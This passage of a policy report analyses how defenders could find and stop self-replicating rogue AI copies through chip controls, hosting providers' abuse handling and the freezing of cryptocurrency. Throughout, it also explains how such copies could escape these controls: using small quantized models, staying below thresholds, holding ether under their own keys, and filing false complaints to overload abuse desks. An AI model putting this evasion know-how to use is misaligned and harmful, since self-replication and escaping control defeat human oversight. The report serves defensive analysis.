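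Two newer US rules govern remote use of chips, but they target China and other countries under US arms embargoes. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes certain chip exports to China conditional on the recipient company rigorously checking its customers' identities, so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a broader control, meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

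The November rule has been in force since November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million on the US government's measure of chip performance. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million on that scale with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, so 12 million is about 760 GPUs. At two GPUs per copy, that is enough for 380 copies in one data centre. A rogue population has no headquarters and could easily stay below the limit. Still, the rule gives data centres around the world a new reason to find out who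 their large customers are.

### Tracking where chips are

Smugglers divert some AI chips and buyers pass others on, so these chips never reach a company that would check its customers. Location checks are meant to find them. In the strictest version, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 100 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a roundabout route or a busy network also causes delay.

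Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has begun to introduce such checks. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

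The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make tracking a legal requirement. The bill allows for inspections, written assurances from companies or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

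The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, but it would not cover chips that stay in the United States. It had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects were good. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on December 3. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

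Location tracking would rarely expose a rogue copy, because it shows where a chip is, not who is using it. A copy on a rented GPU in Singapore runs on a chip that is where Nvidia expects it. Tracking would be more useful against an intermediary who keeps data-centre chips in a flat or an unregistered warehouse, since those chips would report an unexpected location or stop reporting.

### Chips that need a licence to run

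In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed a chip that would work only while its owner held a valid "operating license", which would need periodic renewal. As of late 2026, this is still a proposal. Axios notes that versions of the technology already exist, but that CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them.

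Licensing could help where a hosting company ignores complaints. Defenders could ask the licence issuer to withhold the next renewal, and the host's machines would stop when their current licence expired, whether or not the host cooperated. With monthly renewals, a copy could run for up to a month after the issuer decided to act. Daily renewals would cut that to a day but make honest users more dependent on the issuer's systems.

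However, refusing a chip's licence would also cut off every honest customer on a shared machine. On a hacked server, it would harm the victim, who could have wiped the machine instead. A copy on a licensed chip runs normally until somebody reports it. Licensing therefore doesn't help defenders find a copy, but it makes removal more certain once they have.

### Keeping chips in monitored sites

Two broader plans would combine several of these controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for "compute security", modelled on controls over the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. States would know reliably where high-end AI chips are and keep them from rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and adding location features to chips would help. The paper treats adding location features as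 a well-defined technical task, but considers enforcement, reporting suspicious shipments to allies and checking that old chips have really gone out of use to be much harder, open-ended problems. This fits the American experience, since Nvidia had working location software when Congress had not yet passed a law on the subject.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting,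 intelligence work, electricity data, inspections and whistleblower tips. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring to build into them.

The plan is designed to stop the training of new and more powerful models. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a limit of 16 is strict for that purpose, but it is loose for a rogue population. Sixteen H100s could run eight copies of the larger model that Palisade tested, and the population could use many such sites. Inspectors would start by checking whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. A rogue copy is an existing model, so to help against rogue agents, inspectors would also need to know whose model was running and on whose behalf.

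The proposed ban on large training runs would also help by limiting how capable future open-weight models could become, and so what a population could upgrade to, although models already in circulation would remain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### Where the controls fall short

The controls differ widely in which copies they could reach:

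| Where a copy runs | Who can stop it | What the proposed controls would add |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's closed model, through an account | The developer, for all copies at once | Little, since the developer already has full control |
| A large US cloud | The provider, within minutes of identifying it | Verified names for foreign customers |
| A small GPU cloud abroad | The provider, if it chooses to act | Licences that an outside body can withhold |
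| A peer-to-peer marketplace | The marketplace or the machine's owner | Little, especially for consumer hardware |
| A hacked server | The server's owner, once told | Almost nothing, since the registered user is genuine |
| Private hardware held by an intermediary | The intermediary or the local police | A chance of spotting data-centre chips in the wrong place |
| A disk in storage | Whoever holds the disk | Nothing, since a dormant copy uses no GPU |

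Small models weaken almost every entry in the right-hand column. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) multiplied by the space each one takes up. Qwen3.5-122B has 122 billion parameters at about one byte each, which is why it needed two data-centre GPUs. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion. If someone rounds its weights to half a byte each, with some loss of ability, they take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for working memory on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card. The smaller model was also better at copying itself in Palisade's tests.

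A copy that earns enough to rent data-centre chips for a year could instead pay an intermediary to buy them. Renting a two-GPU machine for a year costs $44,000–70,000, and two H100s cost about $62,500 at the 2025 price, excluding the server.

Compute controls work better against large models. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter, which takes seven or eight closely linked H100s. Few hacked servers or private homes have similar hardware. Defenders who control the big machines could therefore push a population towards weaker models, which earn less and make more mistakes, even if they can't deny it compute altogether.

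Controls on new chips also don't cover chips already sold. Suppose 5 million data-centre GPUs without a licensing mechanism are in use when a law starts requiring one in every new chip. If a quarter of the remaining old chips stop working each year, about 1.2 million would still run after five years. They would make up less than 1% of the world's GPUs if the total stock doubled every year, but a thousand copies of the larger model need only 2,000 chips. The number of old chips would take about 27 years to fall to that level.

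These numbers are assumed, and old chips become less attractive because they use more electricity than new ones for the same work. But data centres often sell their old GPUs instead of destroying them, and the buyers may be small firms and individuals whom nobody monitors. Software such as Fleet Intelligence can cover existing chips much sooner, but only if whoever runs them installs it and leaves it on, which an intermediary hiding a rogue copy would not do.

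## Providers' incentives to remove malicious automated customers

Most controls on compute work only if a provider uses them, and a provider that removes a rogue copy gives up a paying customer. The people the copy hacks or defrauds are usually somebody else's customers. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues (2012) point out in *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* that malicious software does much of its harm to third parties, while the cost of removing it falls largely on internet providers. Providers therefore remove less of it than would be best for everyone.

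### What a removal costs the host

Suppose a rogue AI copy rents a two-GPU machine for $150 a day, and the host keeps $45 of that as profit. Each complaint about a customer takes $100 of staff time to check, and one in ten is correct, so the host spends $1,000 on checks for every rogue customer it finds. If that customer would have stayed another 30 days, the host also loses $1,350 in profit, so the removal costs it $2,350 in total. If the copy would have done $10,000 of damage in those 30 days, removing it is worthwhile for society, but the host saves money only if it would have borne about a quarter of the damage itself.

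These figures are assumed and depend on demand for GPUs. A host with a waiting list can rent the machine to someone else within a day, which cuts the lost profit to $45 and the break-even share to about 10%. A host with idle machines loses more by removing a customer, and is also the most likely to accept one that others have refused.

Some rogue customers cost the host money. If a copy pays with a stolen card, the cardholder's bank takes the payment back after the host has supplied the electricity and the machine. A copy that attacks the host's own systems can disrupt other customers. Wear on the hardware matters less, because GPU customers pay for heavy use.

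Other networks can also make a bad customer expensive by putting the provider on a blocklist, a shared list of addresses whose traffic they refuse. For *Economics of Malware*, Van Eeten and Bauer (2008) interviewed 57 professionals from internet service providers (ISPs), banks, software companies and other organisations. One security expert told them that listing a single customer's address had "exactly zero impact on the ISP". But when spammers opened more than a thousand email accounts at one ISP, its mail servers were blocklisted, which cut off its outgoing mail and led to 30,000 calls from customers. At another ISP's estimate of €8 per incoming call, those calls would have cost about €240,000. The blocklisted ISP then tightened its sign-up procedure and spent millions on monitoring equipment.

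Blocklists put less pressure on the largest companies, since blocking them would also cut off many honest users. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) found two IP addresses that each served more than 230,000 malicious domains, largely because attackers were using Cloudflare's services to hide where their sites were hosted. Attackers prefer reputable networks because these are less likely to be blocked.

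### What ISPs did about botnets

The best evidence on how providers respond to these incentives comes from botnets. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from a spam trap, an internet domain that exists only to receive junk mail. Between 2005 and 2008 the trap recorded 138 million addresses, most of them probably belonging to infected computers, which the researchers matched to 200 ISPs in 40 countries. Of the world's ISPs, which numbered at least 4,000, ten accounted for about 30% of the addresses worldwide and 50 for more than half.

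ISPs of similar size differed about a hundredfold in the number of infected machines, and often more than tenfold within one country. Revenue per customer made no difference, and large ISPs had slightly fewer infected machines relative to their size than small ones. Spam is an imperfect measure of infection, because an ISP that stops home computers from sending mail directly can look cleaner than it is. Still, differences this large suggest that ISPs facing the same laws and competitors had considerable freedom to do more.

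Few providers used it on a scale that matched the problem. One ISP with over four million customers contacted about 1,000 a month about infections. Even if only 1% of its customers were infected, it did not contact about 39,000 of them in a given month.

The concentration of infected machines suggests that an agreement among a few big companies could achieve a lot. Hofmeyr and colleagues tested this in a simulated internet of 10,000 networks, in which each participating network filtered out 20% of malicious traffic. Filtering by the 20 largest networks reduced malicious traffic more than filtering by 3,000 networks chosen at random, but the benefit fell quickly if fewer than three-quarters of the 20 took part.

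An agreement of this kind would work less well against rogue agents that rent their machines. Infected home computers are concentrated in large ISPs because most people buy internet access from them. A rogue agent can choose a host for its lax security, whereas the owners of those computers did not choose their ISP for that reason. Van Eeten and colleagues caution that many other kinds of online crime thrive on the weakest providers.

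### The quarantine experiment

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European ISP to test what happens when it isolates infected customers. These customers had cameras, storage drives or other devices infected with Mirai, a program that recruits such devices into botnets. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The ISP quarantined one group, whose members could reach only 41 approved websites and saw a page explaining how to remove the infection. It emailed the second group the same advice and left the third alone for 14 days.

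| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email notices made no measurable difference to how long Mirai infections lasted, but quarantine cut the median infection time by about 60% compared with no notice. If quarantine cut a rogue copy's average survival time by the same proportion, a reproduction number R of 2 would fall to about 0.8, and the population would shrink. However, the groups were small, and Mirai is unusually easy to remove because it disappears when someone restarts the device, while an AI copy with its weights on disk could start again with the machine.

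*Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), a follow-up study of customers with vulnerable servers, found a smaller gap. It reported that 87% of quarantined customers fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who received only an email and over half of those who received no notice.

Quarantine worked, but it annoyed customers and cost the ISP money. In the Mirai trial, 21 of the 40 quarantined customers contacted the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who received an email. Some quarantined customers ran small businesses from home and could not work. Michel van Eeten told the Dutch trade magazine Computable that one or two calls a year wipe out an ISP's profit on a customer. The ISP in the trial never quarantined its business customers or those of its cheaper brand.

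These results apply best to copies on hacked machines, whose owners want the intruder gone once they know about it. When the copy itself is the customer, a warning only prompts it to move, so the host has to end the service without the customer's help.

### How hosts handle complaints

Most hosting companies have a team, called the abuse desk, that receives complaints about customers. *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites* (Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon, 2013) tested these teams by opening accounts at 22 web hosts and staging attacks on the researchers' own sites. Free security tools could have caught most of the attacks, but in 25 days only one host noticed anything, and it took 17 days. The researchers then sent daily complaints about a fake banking site and a malicious file. Half the hosts never replied, although seven of the other eleven answered within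 a day.

Three hosts that seemed to share a support team responded much more thoroughly. After receiving complaints about two of the researchers' accounts, they closed every account the group held with them within hours. Closing linked accounts could remove many copies at once if the population had reused names or payment details.

Newer evidence suggests that complaints still often go unanswered. *ReDence* (2026), a study of an AI system that detects scam websites, reported 4,042 malicious sites to their 71 hosting providers and to browser security services. Twenty-seven providers did not respond, and 18 only acknowledged the report. The other 26 confirmed that the reports had helped them take down 583 sites, or 14%. Other hosts may have removed sites without saying so, since the share of sites offline rose from 18% to 41%.

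Hosts notice even less abuse when nobody complains. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of shared hosting companies, found that most focus on keeping their own infrastructure reliable, and some rely mainly on customers to report problems. That can work when an intruder has taken over a customer's site, but not when the customer is a rogue agent, which will not report itself.

The law mostly requires hosts to respond to complaints rather than search for offenders. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts are not liable for illegal material that customers store with them if they do not know about it and act quickly once they do. Hosts must provide a way to report such material, and a sufficiently clear report counts as knowledge, but governments may not require them to monitor all their customers. A host that suspends an account must also generally give the customer its reasons, which could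 show a rogue population how it was detected.

AI developers have stronger reasons to act than most hosts, because the press will name them if their models cause harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Over ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned the accounts it identified and notified victims. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. Among cloud providers, Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it was blocking about 1.6 million automated sign-up attempts an hour. People ran the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI described. None of these figures measures the share of malicious accounts that the companies missed.

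### A rogue agent that pays on time

Almost none of the pressures on hosts apply to a copy that pays its bills and earns its money from ordinary freelance work, and such a copy is a better customer for the host than many legitimate start-ups. No cardholder disputes its payments, and its address stays off the blocklists. If it pays in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse the transaction.

Even a host that learns a customer is a rogue AI may have no duty to act. Giving a false name probably breaks the terms of service, which allows the host to close the account but does not require it to. A well-behaved agent is also hard to classify as illegal content, so a report that a customer is an AI nobody controls might not give the host knowledge of anything unlawful. The copy could still help the population grow and do harm later, somewhere else. That harm is also an externality, but there is no victim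 yet who could demand compensation.

### Ways to change the incentives

Shared indicators are signs of known copies that one company passes to others, such as wallet addresses, stolen login details or the servers the copies contact. They make it easier for a host to find copies among its customers. A survey cited by Hofmeyr and colleagues found that Dutch ISPs contacted only about 10% of infected customers because each ISP had an incomplete list. The ISPs believed they were contacting every infected customer they knew of. Australia addressed the same problem by combining infection reports into a single feed for its ISPs.

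Rogue copies could quickly make such lists outdated by changing wallets and servers. The weights are a poor indicator of a rogue copy, because thousands of honest customers run the same open models. Sharing customer data also raises privacy problems. Some European ISPs told Van Eeten and Bauer that their legal departments, worried about privacy rules, limited how far security staff could track malicious activity even on the company's own network. A list of only wallets and servers would reveal less about honest customers than one with names and payment records.

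Mandatory reporting would help investigators connect copies at different hosts. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 already requires cloud companies to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, meaning one that causes, or could cause, serious disruption, financial loss or damage. A host could reasonably conclude that a quiet copy did not qualify. A separate duty to report suspected ownerless agents would cover such copies, but it would also produce many false reports that somebody would have to check.

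Governments could also pay for removals. Hofmeyr and colleagues describe a German plan to fund a national call centre for customers with infected computers, and a proposal in Luxembourg to subsidise clean-up. In the earlier example, a bounty of more than $2,350 per confirmed copy would make removal profitable for the host. But it would also reward fraud, because anyone could rent a two-GPU machine for a day for less than $200, install an open-weight model, report it as a rogue copy and collect the money. Investigators could refuse to pay unless they could link the copy to a known population, but then the bounty would do little to uncover new ones. Paying for the checks, whether or not they find anything, would avoid this problem and cover $1,000 of the host's $2,350 cost.

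Liability shifts the cost to the host instead. Van Eeten and colleagues cite a proposal for fixed damages against ISPs that fail to act promptly on requests to remove infected machines. With fixed damages, victims don't have to prove how much of their loss one provider caused. The difficulty of proving this is a main reason legal scholars doubt that ordinary liability would work. The damages would have to be large. If the authorities catch one in ten hosts that ignore a rogue customer, the penalty in the example must exceed $23,500 to make removal cheaper. Liability for failing to act on a report also doesn't cover copies that nobody has reported.

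Heavy penalties could lead hosts to suspend customers without checking. To get rid of one rogue, a web host would lose far less by suspending ten customers who each pay $10 a month than by spending $1,000 to investigate them, though a GPU host would hesitate to drop ten who each pay $45 a day. Canali and colleagues also sent false complaints about harmless sites, and five hosts either acted against the customer or threatened to. One suspended the account the same day, and another deleted all the pages on the site. A rogue population could exploit this by filing thousands of false complaints, which would get honest customers suspended and keep abuse desks too busy to look for copies. Penalties would be safer if they applied only to reports that an independent body had checked, and if customers could appeal quickly to a person.

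## Tracing, freezing and seizing rogue agents' money

Defenders can attack a copy through its money, because even a host that ignores complaints will switch off a customer that stops paying. Nobody has documented a case of police or companies freezing a rogue AI's funds, so the evidence comes from action against human criminals. The best-documented cases are two very large thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges, Bybit in 2025 and Binance in 2026. US investigators attribute both to North Korean hackers.

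### Wallets, keys and stablecoins

A rogue agent has no legal identity, so it would struggle to open a bank account, but it could create a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's permission. A program picks a very large random number, the private key, and calculates an address from it. Anyone can send coins to the address, but only someone with the key can sign a payment out of it. The wallet is the software that stores the key. The coins exist only as entries in a blockchain, a public record of payments that thousands of computers keep in sync.

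An agent can create a new wallet address in a fraction of a second for free. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that the blockchain's rules give nobody a way to disable such a wallet, and that each copy of the agent could hold a separate wallet and keep everything it earns.

The prices of bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, can change by several per cent in a day, so an agent that owes rent in dollars would probably prefer a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to exchange for one dollar. The largest is Tether's USDT, with more than $180 billion in circulation according to Whale Alert's *Tether froze $4.2B in USDT over 3 years* (2026). Its main rival is Circle's USDC. Both companies can block any address from moving their tokens, a power that nobody has over bitcoin or ether.

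Some AI agents already fund themselves with cryptocurrency, with their makers' approval. In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to raise money and create successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls an agent's balance of income and spending its "digital metabolism" and reports that some of the agents survived under market pressure while others died out. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes the Spore.fun agents as impossible for any human to stop, and points to services that sell access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, argues instead that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, because someone can still shut down the servers it runs on. A shutdown can stop a single copy, but if another copy has the key to the wallet, it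 can use the remaining money to pay for a replacement.

### How defenders trace and freeze money

Suppose a host shuts down a rogue copy, saves its disk and finds a wallet address in its files. Investigators can look up every payment that address made or received. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (2026) describes how to follow the money from there. At each step, investigators consider only later payments that could have carried the coins, and count only the part that came from the address they are tracing. If the copy sent $1,000 to an address that already held $9,000, they follow only $1,000. When someone swaps one kind of coin for another, the blockchain records both sides of the swap, so investigators can keep tracing in the new coin.

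A trace ends when the money runs out or reaches a service such as an exchange, which pools its customers' coins. The exchange's internal records show which customer received the deposit, and police can ask for them.

Investigators also look for addresses that belong to the same owner. Bitcoin addresses that jointly fund one payment usually do, and so do addresses that received their first coins from the same source. *LOCARD* (2026), which presents an AI agent for tracing money across blockchains, found groups of addresses with a shared first source among those used by the Bybit hackers. A rogue population could leave a similar pattern. If each copy pays to set up the next, the transfers between their wallets are public, and one known wallet could lead investigators to many copies. These links would only be probable, because two addresses that received coins from the same exchange may have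 nothing else in common.

Once investigators have a list of addresses, they send it to exchanges and stablecoin issuers. An exchange can refuse withdrawals because it holds the keys to its customers' coins. An issuer adds the addresses to a blacklist in the program that runs its token. *StableAML* (2026) explains that the owners of blacklisted addresses can then neither transfer the tokens nor redeem them for dollars.

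Seizing money takes longer than freezing it. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) describes the American process for seizing the Binance money. An issuer may freeze tokens voluntarily, a court then orders that nobody move them, and prosecutors file for forfeiture, which would make the government their legal owner. The government doesn't have the hackers' keys, so Circle has agreed to create replacement tokens if the prosecutors win. Victims may have to wait years for their money. Against a rogue AI, however, freezing the tokens achieves most of what seizure would, because a copy can't pay its rent with frozen tokens, whoever legally owns them.

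No company can block bitcoin or ether that an agent holds under its own key, though investigators can watch the coins move. A court order has no effect unless someone with the key obeys it. Police could take the coins if they found the key. Human criminals can memorise a key or hide it on paper, but a copy of an agent has to keep its key somewhere a program can read, often on the machine it runs on. A host that saves the disk before wiping it may therefore get the money too, unless the copy has encrypted the key or another copy moves the coins first.

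### How much issuers freeze

Tether had frozen more than $4.4 billion and supported over 2,300 investigations by April 2026, according to yyctrader in *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. Its individual freezes have grown quickly. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) lists a $182 million freeze in January 2026, linked to Venezuela's state oil company, as Tether's largest up to then. Tether froze $344 million in April and $971 million after the Binance theft in October. Circle had frozen much less, a little over $1 billion according to the research that *StableAML* cites, before its freezes after the Binance theft roughly doubled that total.

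These totals are a poor guide to how many rogue wallets issuers could handle. Tether froze $2.24 billion at 4,858 addresses in one 12-month period, according to the law firm EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* That is about 13 addresses a day, averaging $460,000 each. A rogue copy saving for a second machine might hold $1,500. A thousand such copies with separate wallets would hold $1.5 million in total, less than 0.1% of what Tether froze in that period, but stopping them would require about a fifth as many address freezes. Tether could freeze far more addresses than it did, because adding one to a blacklist takes seconds, but establishing whose they are is slower.

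The T3 Financial Crime Unit was set up to shorten that stage. Tether, the TRON blockchain network and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, launched it in September 2024. TRON DAO's *$450 Million Frozen And Counting* reports that the unit has frozen more than $450 million and intercepted 43.9% more criminal money in 2025 than in 2024. But if the 2024 figure covers only the unit's first four months, its monthly average fell by about half. The unit's speed is more relevant to rogue agents. According to Unchained's *T3 Financial Crime Unit Says It Has Frozen More Than $450 Million*, it has identified suspicious payments and frozen the money within 24 hours in several urgent cases, including violent crimes, but those cases had a victim who raised the alarm.

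The GENIUS Act, a US law that President Trump signed in July 2025, will require stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens when they receive a lawful order. The order must describe the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to appeal. Issuers must also follow the anti-money-laundering rules that apply to banks, which include watching for suspicious payments. American platforms can offer a foreign issuer's coins only if the issuer has the same technical ability to freeze, seize or destroy them. The act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Tether and Circle could already freeze tokens, so the main change is that smaller competitors can't attract US customers by promising never to do so. The requirements don't cover bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer.

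### The Bybit theft

On February 19, 2025, hackers tampered with the wallet software that Bybit, a large exchange, used to protect its reserves. Two days later, they tricked Bybit staff into signing away control of a wallet. *The Bybit Hack*, by TRM Labs, puts the loss at about $1.5 billion, nearly twice what TRM Labs believes North Korea stole in all of 2024.

According to *RiskTagger* (2025), the hackers took 401,000 ether worth $1.07 billion and about $330 million in three other tokens that represent ether on deposit. None of it was in USDT or USDC. The team behind one of the smaller tokens, cmETH, stopped withdrawals and recovered all 15,000 of the stolen tokens, worth $43 million, but nobody could do the same for the ether.

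The hackers gathered the coins in one account and then spread them over a large number of others, as *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026) describes. From there they moved most of the money onto other blockchains, chiefly Bitcoin's. *LOCARD* found a surge of swaps from ether to bitcoin between March 1 and 3. By March 4, they had converted 83% of the money into bitcoin and divided it among nearly 7,000 wallets, according to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who published regular updates on the search:

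| Date in 2025 | Days since theft | Traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 11 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| March 20 | 27 | 89% | 8% | 4% |
| April 21 | 59 | 69% | 28% | 4% |

Investigators can sometimes recover a lost trail. In late March, they could trace more of the money stolen from Bybit than they could at the start of the month. After two months they could still trace more than two-thirds of it but had frozen less than 4%. Bybit had to cover its customers' losses with loans and purchases of ether.

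### The Binance theft

Issuers did much better after the theft from Binance, the world's largest exchange, on October 29, 2026. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* reports that the hackers emptied wallets on ten blockchains. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Tether froze $971 million in USDT 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze $823 million in USDC three minutes later.

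By November 23, the US government had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, or about 46% of the loss, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Bureaucracy Times cautions that the department hasn't said how much of this Binance has got back. The total includes the $1.17 billion that prosecutors now want forfeited, because Circle had already frozen it. The court had not ruled as of the day after the filing, when Stone described the case in *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (2026).

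The main reason for the difference is that much of the Binance money was in stablecoins. The hackers also held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which was as far out of reach as the Bybit money, and they were still converting other assets. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that the tracing firm Elliptic followed $175 million into about 2,300 bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze.

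The size of the theft also helped defenders. Nobody can swap $1.8 billion of stablecoins within 40 minutes without getting a much worse price, and Binance noticed the loss at once. A rogue copy that earns $300 in USDT could exchange it for ether in under a minute, and no victim would be looking for the money.

### Where the money gets out of reach

Ordinary criminals already make that exchange routinely. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) followed 1,832 payments of more than $1,000 that victims were tricked into sending to scammers' addresses. Excluding one unusual transfer of $68 million, victims sent about $82 million in the stablecoins USDT and USDC and $12 million in ether. By the time the money left the scammers' network, most of it was in ether.

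The scammers sent $38 million of the ether and about $100 in USDT directly to a mixer. A mixer pools many users' coins and pays them out to new addresses, so the blockchain doesn't show which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. Investigators can sometimes match deposits to withdrawals by their timing and size, which is easier with millions of dollars than with a few hundred.

Privacy coins hide each transaction's sender, recipient and amount on the blockchain itself. They leave investigators less information than mixers do, but many large exchanges have stopped trading them, and fewer sellers accept them.

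Blocking withdrawals also works only if the exchange is willing to do it. Exchanges vary in how carefully they check customers, and even the largest have had criminals as customers. The journalists' network ICIJ found that a Russian money launderer who moved cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at the exchange HTX.

Human thieves usually want cash in the end, so they have to go through an exchange or a broker. A rogue AI mainly needs computing power, and it can pay some sellers directly in cryptocurrency. It might even avoid payments by working for a GPU owner in return for time on the machine, which would leave no blockchain transactions to trace. But the AI would then depend on a person who knows about it and could switch it off.

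However, defenders can also act when a copy pays sellers directly. A company that rents out GPUs for ether can check the paying address against the same lists that exchanges use and refuse the order. The copy would keep its coins but have fewer places to spend them. This may be the most useful measure against self-held coins, but it depends on sellers, who lose a customer each time they refuse an order, as they do when they act on abuse complaints.

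### Harm to innocent holders

Because coins change hands, a freeze can catch someone who had no part in the crime. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the wallets the issuers targeted did not belong to the hackers. A campaign against rogue agents could be harder on bystanders, because a working agent deals with ordinary people. It might pay a freelance designer in USDC or sell its services to a small firm, and either would then be directly linked to a flagged wallet.

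Getting frozen money released is difficult. EMM Legal reports that Tether has removed only 3.6% of the addresses it ever blacklisted, and that it destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025. The low removal rate could mean that Tether rarely makes mistakes, or that people with small balances don't hire a lawyer to challenge a freeze. EMM Legal advises on such challenges, so it has an interest in the second explanation.

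A population could also try to get innocent people's wallets frozen. After the United States imposed sanctions on the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, a prankster used it to send small amounts of ether to celebrities, whose wallets then had a connection to a banned service. A rogue AI could do the same to thousands of strangers. If issuers froze every wallet with any link to a known copy, they would freeze a great deal of innocent people's money and very little of the population's. They could avoid this by freezing a wallet only when tainted coins make up most of its balance, but a copy could then protect its savings by mixing them with legitimate income.

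### What lost income does to growth

A copy that rents its machine has to pay for itself before it can pay for another, so losing a small part of its income can take away much of its ability to replicate. Let y be a copy's daily income, c its daily running cost, k the cost of starting a new copy and s the share of income that defenders freeze. If the copy saves everything it doesn't spend on running costs, its replication rate is

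b = ((1 − s)y − c)/k

Suppose the copy earns $300 a day and pays $150 for a two-GPU machine, and that a new copy needs $1,500 to cover its first ten days. With no losses, b is 0.1 per day. If defenders also shut down 5% of copies a day by other means (d = 0.05), the reproduction number R is 2. The table shows what happens as they freeze more of the income:

| Share of income frozen | Left after rent, per day | b | R |
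|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 10% | $120 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| 25% | $75 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 40% | $30 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 50% | $0 | 0 | 0 |

Freezing a quarter of the income halves b and stops the population from growing. If defenders freeze more than half, a copy can't cover its rent and shuts down when its savings run out.

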